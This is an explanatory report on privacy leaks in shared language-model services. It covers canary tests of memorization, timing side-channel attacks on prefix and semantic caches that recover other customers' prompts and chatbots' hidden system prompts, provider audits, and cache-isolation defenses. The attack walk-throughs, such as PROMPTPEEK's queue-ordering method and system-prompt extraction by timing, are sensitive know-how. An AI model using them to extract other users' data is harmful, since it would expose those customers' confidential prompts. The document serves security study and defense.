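A language model learns to give high probability to the text it trains on. Ideally it does this by learning general patterns, such as that "customer" often comes before "support", but it can also memorize a particular string, especially one that appears many times. Suppose a provider trains a text generator on all its tenants' messages, and one tenant's staff often write "the archive door code is 418203". Someone at another company who types "the archive door code is" might then get the real number as a suggestion, even without access to the first company's files, because the model's weights would encode it.

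Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a test for this. The tester plants a random phrase, called a canary, in the training data, trains the model, and measures how much more likely the model finds the canary than similar phrases it has never seen. If R is the set of all phrases that the tester could have planted, and the model ranks them from most to least likely, then

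exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank of the canary)

A six-digit door code allows 1,000,000 possible phrases, and log₂ of 1,000,000 is about 19.9. If the model ranks the planted code first, its exposure is 19.9, the maximum, and an attacker who can see the model's probabilities would guess it on the first attempt. At rank 1,000, the exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10, and the attacker would need up to a thousand guesses instead of a million. At rank 500,000, the exposure is 1, which is no evidence of memorization. A canary reaches an exposure of 10 or more by luck alone about once in 1,000 tests (2⁻¹⁰).

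The researchers tried this on Smart Compose, a Google feature that completes sentences in Gmail. Even 10,000 copies of a canary raised its exposure only to about 10, so training had made the model more likely to produce the phrase, but still very unlikely to do so. They also trained a much smaller model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and extracted three real secrets from it, credit card and social security numbers, each in under an hour. Memorization evidently depends on the model, the data and the training, so a provider has to test its own system.

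According to Slack, its predictive models receive scores and counts, and rank phrases that the user's own workspace already contains. Such a model can't output another company's door code. Its rankings could still reveal something subtler, as BAO's choice of query plans did, and an attacker might use them for membership inference. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on Slack.

### Protecting a message and protecting a company

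Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one part of its training data. Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the procedure would produce almost the same range of models with or without the record. The term δ, normally tiny, allows for rare failures. In practice, the training program limits how far one record can move the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size.

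Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and each record is one message. However long an attacker studies the finished model, their odds that a certain message was in the training data can shift by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that the message was there can therefore end up no more than 52.5% confident.

But a company sends many messages, and if the two datasets differ in k records, the guarantee weakens to a factor of e^(kε), a result called group privacy. For a company with 50 messages, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and the attacker's confidence could rise to 99.3%. With 10,000 messages it is e^1000, and the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The real leak may be much smaller than these upper limits, but the provider can't promise that it is.

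This matters because companies repeat their secrets across many messages. If a takeover's code name appears in 3,000 messages, deleting one of them hardly changes the model. The training could therefore satisfy the definition for single messages even if the model memorizes the name.

To protect the whole company, the provider has to treat everything one tenant contributes as a single record and limit its size. For example, Slack might count how often people answer good news with a party emoji. If it protects single reactions with ε = 1, it can add random noise from a Laplace distribution that averages 1 in size. If it protects tenants instead, it might count at most 100 reactions from each, and the noise then has to average 100. With 1,000 tenants at the limit, the total is 100,000 and the noise is 0.1% of it. With 20 tenants, the total is 2,000 and the noise is 5%. A provider with many tenants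 can therefore protect each one without adding much noise to a simple count, though the limit gives a bank with 50,000 such reactions the same weight as a bakery with 100. A model with millions of weights needs far more data to offset the noise.

The guarantee also weakens with every release. If the provider retrains monthly on the same tenants' data with ε = 1 each time, the simple rule of adding the values gives ε = 12 after a year.

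Carlini, Liu and colleagues found that differentially private training kept their canaries' exposure close to chance even when ε was too large for the formula to guarantee any privacy. So the method may prevent memorization even without a useful guarantee. Slack's principles don't mention differential privacy or canary tests.

### What a customer can check

Customers can check their own settings. AWS lets them look up the opt-out policy that applies to each account. In Microsoft's Foundry, customers with Microsoft's approval can turn off the storage of prompts for abuse review and confirm that it is off, but this doesn't show whether their data is used for training. Google Cloud promises not to train models on customer data without permission. In *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, a post on Google's developer forum, msamo asked whether any setting showed if a customer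 had given that permission. Even a perfect settings page would only record what the customer asked for, and customers can't see the training itself.

A customer could try a crude canary test with two workspaces, planting an odd phrase in one and watching for it in the other. If the phrase appeared, that would be strong evidence of a leak. If it didn't, the provider might not have retrained the model yet, or the model might have memorized the phrase but ranked another suggestion above it. To calculate the exposure, the customer would need the model's probabilities for all the alternatives, but Slack's suggestions don't include them. With AWS, the test might breach the contract, because the terms forbid customers to try to "reproduce the training data of AI Services", which, read literally, includes a customer's own canary.

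Slack says it aggregates customers' data and removes the link to its source. Aggregation hides a customer's data better when the total includes more customers. If a total combines data from only two companies, either can subtract its own share and learn the other's. A customer can't see how many companies contributed, or whether one supplied nearly all the data.

Filtering is about as hard to check, because the customer can't see the filter's rules or what got past them. A program can reliably remove card numbers, which have a fixed format, but it can't identify "Heron" as the code name of a takeover.

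With per-tenant models, the provider makes the simplest promise, that one customer's data never enters a model that serves another. A single phrase appearing in the wrong workspace would show that the provider had broken this promise, and an auditor can check which files each training job read. The customer still has to trust the provider not to keep a second copy of the data for other purposes. As with databases, small customers get worse predictions, so Slack is generous to offer global models to customers who opt out.

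Differential privacy gives the strongest protection if the provider implements it correctly, but it is the hardest to confirm from outside. The value of ε describes all the models that the training procedure might have produced, and a customer sees the behavior of only one. To support its claim, the provider would have to publish ε and δ, state whether they protect a message or a whole company, and let an auditor inspect the code and run the training with canaries. The canaries could expose a false claim, but finding no leak wouldn't prove that the guarantee holds, because a stronger attack might still find one.

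## What response times reveal about other customers' prompts

A customer of a service with a shared prefix cache can send a text and time the first token of the reply to find out whether another customer has recently sent the same text. If the reply starts unusually fast and the customer has never sent the text before, another customer probably has.

Longer stored prefixes save more time. In Addagada's test, a stored prefix of 2,119 tokens cut the TTFT from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds, and one of 1,447 tokens cut it from 104.1 to 38.7, a saving of about a twentieth of a millisecond per stored token. These times come from the engine's own counters, so they exclude the network delays a distant customer would also face. Addagada repeated the test on a laptop with a different engine, where a stored prefix of 781 tokens cut the TTFT from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds. The effect evidently comes from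 prefix caching in general and not from one engine's code.

A fast reply doesn't show which tenant sent the text, and the test works only while the engine keeps the text's blocks. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), how useful a fast reply is depends on the text. It can confirm that somebody is using a company's confidential instructions, or show that somebody is having a model read a merger document.

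Sending a text to test it also stores it, so a second attempt would hit the attacker's own copy. The attacker therefore gets one clean measurement per text until the engine discards the stored blocks.

### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

More ambitious attacks try to recover text the attacker doesn't have. A prefix cache makes this easier because a partly correct guess still matches up to its first error. If the engine can match single tokens, the attacker can guess the next token, check it, add it to the known text and repeat. For a 50-token prompt with ten plausible options at each position, this takes at most 500 guesses, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 10⁵⁰.

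Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented such an attack, PROMPTPEEK, in *I Know What You Asked* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The original attack uses only the order in which replies arrive, although Addagada describes it as comparing patterns of response times. When several requests were waiting, SGLang by default served those with the longest stored prefix first.

Suppose the attacker knows that a prompt begins "Imagine you are" and wants to find the next word. They send a group of dummy requests with an unlikely ending, "Imagine you are %", then one request for each candidate, such as "a", "an" and "the", and then more dummies. The first dummies leave their four tokens in the cache, so the later ones match four tokens. A wrong candidate matches only three, so SGLang moves it to the back of the queue. The right candidate matches four because the victim's prompt is already in the cache,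 and its reply arrives between the two groups of dummies.

The attacker is an ordinary user who knows the server's default settings and how the model splits text into tokens. A language model on the attacker's own machine proposes likely next tokens. The researchers ran the attack on their own SGLang server, with the model Llama 2 13B on one A100. They used three kinds of prompt, which account for the ranges in the last column:

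| Attacker already knows | Attacker recovers | Recovered at least in part | Average requests per prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | 95% | 1,502 to 4,843 |
| The template | The user's own input | 99% | 948 to 3,115 |
| The input and the reply | The template | 98% | 1,298 to 4,641 |

The success rates include partial recoveries, so they overstate how often the attack recovered a whole prompt. With no prior knowledge, it recovered only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts in full and failed completely on 22. The request counts leave out dummy requests, and the researchers measured them with only one simulated user sending prompts. But an attacker who knows a prompt's template can succeed with few requests. From a prompt asking for a diet and exercise plan, the researchers recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

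Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used response times to target a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer adds to every conversation. The attacker shared a local network with an SGLang server running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker could chat with the bot to make the server store the hidden instructions, then send guesses directly to the server.

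The researchers estimated that one extra token saves only about 0.45 milliseconds for this model, so they timed each guess against a deliberately wrong one. A single comparison detected 88% of hits but also reported a hit for 10% of misses. With ten measurements, those figures improved to 99% and 0.3%. The researchers also sent unrelated requests to push the attacker's earlier guesses out of the cache, so that those guesses wouldn't interfere.

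The full attack needed an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries for each token it recovered, with a reported success rate of 89%. But it usually recovered only the opening of a prompt. Even the best 100 of the 200 target prompts yielded an average of only 11.58 tokens each. The longest recovery, 81 tokens, took 10,260 queries. The attacker's guessing model had been trained on prompts from the same collection as the targets, and a real attacker might not have access to such prompts.

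InputSnatch, an attack that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, targets prompts built from a template. The attacker knows the fixed wording and tries likely entries for each field. According to Addagada, the attack recovered 62% of the diseases in medical prompts but only 13.5% of the symptom descriptions, which people can word in many ways. Song and colleagues say that on vLLM, InputSnatch recovers text in blocks of 16 tokens.

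### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores finished replies. When a new request is close enough in meaning to an earlier one, the cache returns the earlier reply without running the model. "Recommend a comedy movie" might get the reply stored for "give me suggestions for a comedy movie". A stored reply arrives in milliseconds and a new one can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell which they received. The attacker also doesn't have to guess the victim's exact words.

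Song and colleagues tested this on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. Their attacker tried to find out whether anyone had asked for help with a meeting about a certain patient and a certain illness. In each of 500 rounds, a simulated victim sent one such request, freely reworded, and four others. The attacker detected 81.4% of the true cases with one test request and 95.4% with five.

False alarms averaged 5.6% with five test requests, but the rate was 15.2% when the victim had asked about the patient the attacker named and a different illness. A hit for "Alice" and "heart disease" is therefore better evidence that someone asked about Alice than that she has heart disease. A hit also gives the attacker the stored reply, which may reveal more than the response time if it was written for another customer.

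InputSnatch also works on semantic caches. Addagada reports that it succeeded in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on which of thirteen areas of law the questions were about. In August 2024, Song and colleagues found semantic caching described in the documentation of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Alibaba's model services. A developer who uses semantic caching must decide which users' requests can be matched with each other.

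### What each kind of question costs

The success rates of these attacks aren't comparable, because the attackers wanted different things. Addagada distinguishes four goals:

| Goal | Question | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | What did someone send? | Vocabulary size to the power of the unknown length |
| Identification | Which of these candidates did someone send? | One per candidate |
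| Confirmation | Did someone send this? | One |
| Enumeration | Which items on this list have people sent? | One per item |

The first formula applies when the attacker has to guess all the unknown tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and an engine that matches single tokens, guessing 16 tokens takes at most 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million attempts, and a good guessing model needs far fewer. With vLLM's 16-token blocks, however, nothing matches until the whole block is right:

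152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

An attacker cannot reconstruct free text this way. But many business prompts come from a template such as "Show transactions for account ... in ...", and an attacker who uses the same application knows the fixed words. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. Whatever the block size, the attacker needs only one request to check whether someone has asked about account 12345678.

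That figure assumes the attacker knows everything else in the block. If the month is in the same block and the attacker doesn't know it, they may need twelve requests. If the block continues into words the victim typed freely, the test is likely to fail. The signal is also weak. Every user's request already matches the application's standard instructions, which come before the number, so a correct guess adds only one matching block. At a twentieth of a millisecond per token, that saves less than a millisecond, which an attacker could rarely detect from a single reply over the internet.

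Long texts are much easier to confirm. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026) describes storing a 619-token system prompt on a rented GPU running vLLM and then trying five candidates of about equal length. The right one took 76 milliseconds and the others 133 to 136, so one request per candidate was enough to identify the prompt. However, the server was nearly idle, and the candidates included the exact text. A candidate that differed from the stored prompt in its first sentence would have matched almost none of it.

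Song and colleagues tried enumeration on a commercial service. They built an application that summarized documents with DeepSeek's model, and gave the attacker a list of 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. The attacker detected 89% of the documents that another user had submitted and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. At those rates, if other users had submitted ten documents from a list of 1,000, the attacker would flag about nine of them and about 50 others. That would still narrow the list to about 60 documents.

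### The Stanford audit of 2024

These attacks matter only if customers who don't trust one another share a cache. In 2024, few providers said whether their customers did. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024, working from Stanford and using only accounts they controlled.

Each of their prompts was 5,000 random letters, so no other customer could plausibly have sent the same opening. To try for a cache hit, they sent a prompt up to 25 times from one account, then sent one with the same first 95% but a different ending from a second account. For a miss, they sent a new prompt. They collected 250 response times of each kind in random order, requesting only one token of output so that the total response time was the time to first token (TTFT).

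If the provider doesn't cache prompts, both groups of times come from the same distribution. That was the null hypothesis, and the researchers tested it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, the test compares the fraction of each group's replies that arrived within t, and it takes the largest gap:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

If 80% of the replies in the hit group and 30% of those in the miss group arrived within 200 milliseconds, D is at least 0.5. With 250 samples in each group, the probability that a gap this large would arise without caching is roughly e^(−250D²). The researchers required a probability below 10⁻⁸, so D had to reach about 0.27. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

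The researchers first had a single account repeat its own prompt. Where they detected caching, they tested prompts that shared only a beginning, then two users in one organization, and finally users in different organizations.

The tests detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of these, customers in different organizations shared a cache: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Replicate, every reply in the hit group was faster than every reply in the miss group, which gave a p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, the smallest possible with 250 samples in each group. The eighth provider, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organization, as its documentation stated.

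OpenAI shared cached prompts between organizations for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, but not for its chat model GPT-4o mini. The researchers detected sharing on the embedding model and Azure's version of it only after sending the first prompt 25 times, perhaps because the requests went to several servers with separate caches.

A provider could have a cache even if the timing test didn't detect one. DeepSeek's replies included the number of cached tokens, which confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits, but they found no difference in response times between hits and misses. Song and colleagues did find a difference at DeepSeek, possibly because their documents were at least twice as long.

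Gu and colleagues could not recover prompts token by token because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. After a single mistake, every later guess fails to match. They thought Song and colleagues' attack was unlikely to be a practical threat at the time, since it ran without internet delays and relied on clearing the cache between measurements.

In October 2024, the researchers told the providers their findings and gave them 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The audit is therefore out of date for several of these companies.

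### Where providers draw the line in 2026

By November 2026, commercial providers generally limited each prompt cache to one organization, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go*. Sun and colleagues, citing the providers' documentation, report that OpenAI separates caches by organization and that Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, when customers use its service directly. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, it separates caches only by organization.

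*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with a version of the Stanford test in November and December 2025. All three kept accounts apart when customers used them directly. But Sun and colleagues tested an unnamed provider where two teams seemed to share a cache. They treat this as an association, because they didn't vary the setting that might have caused it.

The limits don't protect customers who reach a provider through the same account. OpenRouter is a relay that forwards its customers' requests to many providers, by default under its own credentials. When Fahey sent requests through OpenRouter, sharing between accounts reappeared at all three providers. The cache served every test request from the second account at Groq, but only 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter customer supplied their own key for the provider.

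Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in August 2026. They tested the 28 eligible models in OpenRouter's ranking of the most used models. For 12 of them, one account could detect what another had sent. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and the other 15 tests were inconclusive or not completed. A relay can't easily fix this by giving each customer a separate Anthropic workspace, since Anthropic allows only 100 per organization.

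An application that sends all its users' requests under one account has the same problem, as in Song and colleagues' document test. DeepSeek says it separates its customers' caches, and the test application followed DeepSeek's guidelines, but the victim's and the attacker's requests went through the same DeepSeek account.

### Whether a busy server hides the signal

Most of these timing experiments used servers with little traffic. On a busy server, a request may wait behind others, and the wait can vary by more than the time a cache hit saves.

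In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured how clearly response times separated cache hits from misses on a vLLM server with real users. The paper used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average hit and miss times divided by the typical spread of the times. Cohen's d was 0.78 with only ordinary traffic, 0.21 when two additional programs sent requests continuously, and 0.08 with eight. The drop also occurred on a server with two GPUs, but two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

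In a later experiment, a cached text was faster than an uncached one in 69.5% of pairs under ordinary traffic, but in only 52.5%, close to chance, at the worst level of added load. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine pairs would be right 89.5% of the time under ordinary traffic and 56.2% under the worst load. But an attacker can't simply repeat the test nine times, because the first attempt caches the text.

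PROMPTPEEK also becomes less effective under load, for a different reason. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the length of the recovered prompts stayed about the same up to 200 simulated users and then fell. Each user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. With more users, the GPU's memory filled up and the engine discarded the victim's prompt before the attacker had finished recovering it.

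A constantly busy server makes the simpler attacks unreliable, but traffic varies over the day. *Where the Savings Go* reports that providers keep cached text for five minutes to 24 hours, and an attacker who wants to confirm one document can wait for a quiet period within that time. Abu Bakar doesn't consider load a defense either.

*Where the Savings Go* also describes a method that works much better under load. An engine works in steps, and a cache hit leaves it with less to do, so every request waiting behind the hit finishes earlier. The attacker surrounds the test request with their own requests and counts the steps the engine takes to finish them. Ordinary queueing delays affect this count much less than a time in milliseconds.

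The researchers replayed recorded traffic from a real service on one vLLM engine at up to half its capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test of whether the text was cached had an "advantage" of at least 0.98. The advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. An attacker who is right 99% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.98.

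Each such test takes between 20 and 176 requests, and shorter texts need more, so in practice confirmation takes more than the one request in Addagada's table. The method also fails if another customer's request arrives during the attacker's burst. On the GPU in the experiment, the attacker had an 80% chance of avoiding this only if other customers sent fewer than about ten requests per second. With several engines behind a router, the attack worked on texts of at least 4,096 tokens, and less reliably in some setups. An account number in a template is far shorter than any of these texts, and the researchers could detect a single 16-token block only on an idle engine.

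Some providers make timing unnecessary by reporting how many input tokens came from the cache, so that customers can check their discounts. In Fahey's test of Groq through OpenRouter, the difference in response times wasn't statistically significant, but the reported counts showed the sharing every time. Sun and colleagues used such counts to recover text from a prompt, which the Stanford researchers couldn't do. Through one commercial relay, they recovered eight consecutive tokens that their own second account had sent, though they knew in advance that each was one of four words. Heavy load on the server doesn't make the counts noisier. It can interfere only by making the provider discard the cached text sooner or send the test to a machine that doesn't have it.

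## Ways to separate prompt caches, and what each costs

A timing attack on a prefix cache works only if the attacker's request can match blocks that another customer's request left behind. The simplest defense prevents such matches, but the engine must then process the same text again for each customer. Several newer designs keep part of the cache shared to avoid this repeated work.

### A secret in the first block

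The engine finds stored blocks by their hashes, so a provider can separate tenants by giving each one different hashes for the same text. Addagada describes how to do this in KVGov, a proposed control layer for prompt caches. The service keeps a secret key K and derives a salt σ for each tenant:

σ = HMAC(K, tenant ID)

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, so somebody who knows the tenant's ID but not K can't work out σ. The salt then goes into the hash of the first block:

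h₀ = H(σ, first 16 tokens)

The engine computes the later hashes as before, but each includes the previous one, so the salt changes the whole chain. If two tenants send the same 2,000 tokens, none of their 125 block hashes match, and an attacker who sends the victim's exact prompt gets a cache miss, just as with a wrong guess. Addagada found that deriving the salt added about 1.3 microseconds on a laptop. Addagada also reports that salting cuts the attacks' success from 100% to 0%, but both figures follow from the assumptions of a simulation, so the case for salting depends on the strength of the hash function.

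vLLM accepts a salt in an optional request field called cache_salt. According to Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, the project added the field after the timing leak entered the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-46570. The engine doesn't know which tenant a salt belongs to. If customers could fill in the field themselves, an attacker who guessed a victim's salt would be back in the victim's cache, so the gateway should set it after checking the customer's key.

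A salt can be specific to an organization, a workspace, one end user or a single request. *Where the Savings Go* recommends one salt for each group whose members trust one another, supplied by whichever layer of the service can identify those groups. When requests pass through a relay such as OpenRouter, that layer is the relay.

An operator who can't change the engine can get almost the same effect by putting a tenant identifier at the start of every prompt. Pennas and colleagues separated users this way in their tests, with one extra token per user. Unlike a salt, the identifier becomes part of the input the model reads.

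### What full separation loses

With a salt for each tenant, a tenant can still reuse its own earlier text, such as the previous turns of a conversation. It loses the text it has in common with others, and how much that matters depends on the traffic. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured reuse in three public collections of prompts:

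| Collection | Reuse within a user | Reuse between users |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

In their measurements, separating users raised the TTFT by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) measured the effect on throughput, the amount of work a fully loaded service completes. Separating accounts reduced throughput by 5.5% when customers mostly reused their own text and by about 20% when they often shared documents.

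Separate caches also take up more memory. A 2,000-token set of instructions like the travel agency's takes about 100 megabytes to cache, so a hundred tenants with separate copies would use 10 gigabytes to store identical numbers.

Salts don't work for semantic caches. When a cache looks up entries by hash, a salt keeps two tenants' entries apart because even a tiny change in a hash function's input produces an unrelated output. A semantic cache instead represents each request as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for a stored embedding that is close enough. Embeddings are useful because small changes in wording barely change them, and Addagada notes that giving two requests different salts doesn't make their embeddings less similar. The operator has to divide the search index so that each tenant's requests are compared only with that tenant's stored requests. Tenants then can't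 reuse replies to one another's questions. KVGov's simulation assumes lookup by hash, so it doesn't test this remedy.

### Salting where the prompts diverge

Many tenants' prompts begin with the same instructions and differ only towards the end. Addagada therefore proposes boundary salting, which leaves the common blocks unsalted and adds the salt at block k, the first private one:

hₖ = H(σ, hₖ₋₁, tokens of block k)

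The blocks before k keep their ordinary hashes, so every tenant can reuse them. The salt carries through the chain to the blocks after k, so no other tenant can match them.

Suppose a prompt consists of a 2,000-token shared preamble and a 119-token private tail. The preamble fills exactly 125 blocks, so k = 125 if the count starts at 0. If the preamble is stored and the tail isn't, Addagada's measured times for 2,119 tokens (149.6 milliseconds with nothing stored, 32.8 with everything stored) give an estimate of

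32.8 + 149.6 × 119 / 2,119 ≈ 41.2 milliseconds

The three arrangements then compare as follows, provided that some tenant has recently used the preamble:

| Separation | Request | Tokens to process | TTFT (ms) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | New tail | 119 | 41.2 (estimated) |
| None | Tail that another tenant has sent | Almost none | 32.8 (measured) |
| Full | Tenant's first request | 2,119 | 149.6 (measured) |
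| Full | Same tenant, new tail | 119 | 41.2 (estimated) |
| Boundary salt | Tenant's first request | 119 | 41.2 (estimated) |

Boundary salting keeps more of the benefit of sharing than the roughly 93% that Addagada calculates by comparing 41.2 with 32.8 milliseconds. A tenant gets the 32.8-millisecond reply only by sending a tail that is already in the cache, and if that tail came from another tenant, the match is what leaks information. A tenant with a new tail waits 41.2 milliseconds even without separation.

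Under full separation, a tenant incurs the worst-case delay of 149.6 milliseconds only once, because its later requests reuse its own copy of the preamble. The average over 20 requests with different tails is about 46.6 milliseconds. Boundary salting therefore helps most when many tenants each send only a few requests before the engine discards their blocks.

No one has measured boundary salting in a running engine. vLLM's field salts the first block, so the engine would need another setting for the boundary's position. Someone also has to choose k. Addagada suggests using either a rule about what tenants may share or a scan for the first block with personal data, though a scan can miss some of that data.

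Customers of one application all have the same preamble, so they learn nothing about each other from a match on it. This is the argument for leaving the preamble unsalted, but it doesn't cover an outsider on the same engine, who could send a competitor's suspected instructions and learn from a fast reply that the guess was right. Addagada acknowledges that preambles often contain proprietary policies, and that in coding assistants the shared prefix may be the company's own code. Sun and Xiao point out that a hit on even a public preamble shows that somebody used it recently. A provider could protect confidential preambles by giving each application its own salt at block 0 and each of its users another at block k.

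### Sharing only what looks harmless

SafeKV, designed by Chu and colleagues, controls block by block what tenants may share. It is meant to withstand an attacker who can open any number of accounts, send requests in batches and time every token of the replies.

SafeKV marks each new block as private and records who created it. A background process then checks the block's text while the service keeps answering requests. Simple patterns catch items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, and a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, detects personal information in other forms. If the small model's result is uncertain, the large model that serves customers checks the text along with the recent conversation. Blocks that pass become shareable. When a later request reaches a private block that belongs to someone else, it stops matching there and the engine computes the rest.

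The researchers built SafeKV into SGLang and tested it on a server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. In conversations with personal details added, separating users' caches raised the TTFT of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model by 50% over full sharing, while SafeKV raised it by 12%. For DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118% and 34%. SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. These figures were measured on prompts whose secrets were mostly the kind of personal data that the detector looks for. When all users had the same 8,192-token system prompt, a simpler rule of sharing only that prompt did slightly better than SafeKV.

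The small model was right about 97% of the time on ordinary requests but only about half the time on longer ones where the context mattered. DeepSeek-R1 was right more than 90% of the time on those, but it checks a block only if the small model is unsure, so it can't correct the small model's confident mistakes. Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV, since the original code wasn't public, and found that it missed the secrets in about 3% of prompts. The missed secrets included "I work in the only bakery in the city" and "I pick up insulin weekly". A business secret such as a plan to close a factory may contain no personal data, so a system that detected personal data perfectly would still share it.

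SafeKV has a second safeguard for blocks that it shares by mistake. It divides the number of different users who recently hit a block by the number of hits. If one account tests a block 20 times, the ratio is 1/20, and if 20 accounts test it once each, the ratio is 1. The paper gives two conflicting rules for when this ratio triggers an alarm. In the security section and the experiment, SafeKV makes the block private again when the ratio falls too low. An attacker with 20 accounts would avoid that alarm, because the block would look popular. In the design section, a high ratio triggers the alarm if the block previously had one user. That would catch the 20 accounts, but it would also go off when 20 honest customers started asking about the same news article. By the time either alarm goes off, the attacker's first hit has already revealed that the text is in the cache.

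Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), six of whom had worked on PROMPTPEEK, propose a finer-grained design in *CACHEPRUNE*. In an ordinary prefix cache, a match on a later block would confirm all the text before it, so a single secret near the start of a prompt makes everything after it unsafe to share. CachePrune cuts out the sensitive tokens and stores the remaining stretches as separate segments, which the engine can reuse anywhere in another prompt.

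Reusing cached text when the text before it has changed takes more work than prefix caching, because a token's keys and values depend on what precedes it. After the model replies, CachePrune uses its attention scores (how much each token draws on each other token) to find stretches of at least 128 tokens that draw mostly on one another. It marks the quarter of their tokens that depend most on outside text. When a new request contains the same stretch, the engine recomputes the keys and values of the marked tokens and reuses the rest.

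The researchers tested CachePrune on one H100 GPU with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and three collections of long documents:

| Collection | Tokens reused | TTFT with CachePrune (ms) | TTFT without reuse (ms) | Answer quality, with / without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QASPER | 83% | 273 | 797 | 0.28 / 0.30 |
| NarrativeQA | 56% | 705 | 1,675 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| QMSum | 95% | 342 | 1,554 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

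Quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell slightly in two of the three cases. Salting does not lower it. The speed tests favored CachePrune, because before each request the researchers sent a copy with only the sensitive parts replaced, so nearly everything else was ready for reuse. They also compared CachePrune with no reuse at all, although a salted cache would still let each tenant reuse its own text. In real chat logs, with the privacy filter off, CachePrune reused 31% to 50% of tokens.

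Wu and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited tests who learns only whether text was reused. This attacker could not directly recover any token that the detector had marked, but by guessing from the surrounding words, recovered 2.2% of sensitive tokens exactly and 6.4% in meaning. When the researchers deliberately made the detector miss some sensitive tokens, direct recovery rose accordingly. CachePrune offers a strict mode that relies much less on the detector, because it treats everything a user types as sensitive and shares only system prompts and outside documents. These tests don't cover another possible leak. The model computed the stored values for text after a secret while the secret was in its context, so those values may still depend on the secret a little, and the model uses them to produce another customer's reply.

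### Waiting for suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity, a design by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses text rather than what it contains. Each block carries a flag and the ID of the user who created it. Suppose the first user sends a support template followed by "John Doe", and an attacker sends the same template followed by "Alice". CacheSolidarity flags the last block the two requests share. From then on, anyone may reuse the template, but past the flagged block users can reuse only blocks they created themselves. If the attacker then tries "John Doe", from this account or any other, the engine computes the name afresh, so the right guess is no faster than a wrong one.

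The researchers ran CacheSolidarity on vLLM with ten users, one of them an attacker, who each sent 100 requests based on real conversations. They report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches, and an average within 5% to 10% of full sharing. The checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. The researchers measured these figures on workloads they had constructed to have particular amounts of overlap. CacheSolidarity was also faster than their version of SafeKV, partly because SafeKV's small model shared a GPU with the main one. The gap narrowed when the small model had its own GPU.

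The flag comes too late if the attacker's first guess is right and nobody else has used the same opening. If the secret is in the first block, there is also no earlier block to flag. Pennas and colleagues simulated an attacker who guesses hidden words with a language model, and the first guess succeeded for 3.2% of prompts on average. That is a reasonable estimate for someone trying to reconstruct an unknown prompt, but an attacker who already has a document and wants to know whether a rival has submitted it needs only one attempt.

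Sun and Xiao conclude that such designs protect only against tests the attacker doesn't need. That conclusion seems too harsh for applications with many users. If two honest customers have used the bank's template, the flag is set before the attacker arrives, and even a correct first guess at an account number fails. The criticism applies fully to customers who send a confidential document directly, with no common text in front of it.

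The flags can also leak whether another customer has used a particular opening. An attacker could use one account to store a common opening X followed by some text Y, wait, and then send X and Y from another account. If a customer has used X in the meantime, CacheSolidarity will have flagged the end of X, and the second account can't reuse the cached Y. *Where the Savings Go* reports that an attacker can read the flags with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

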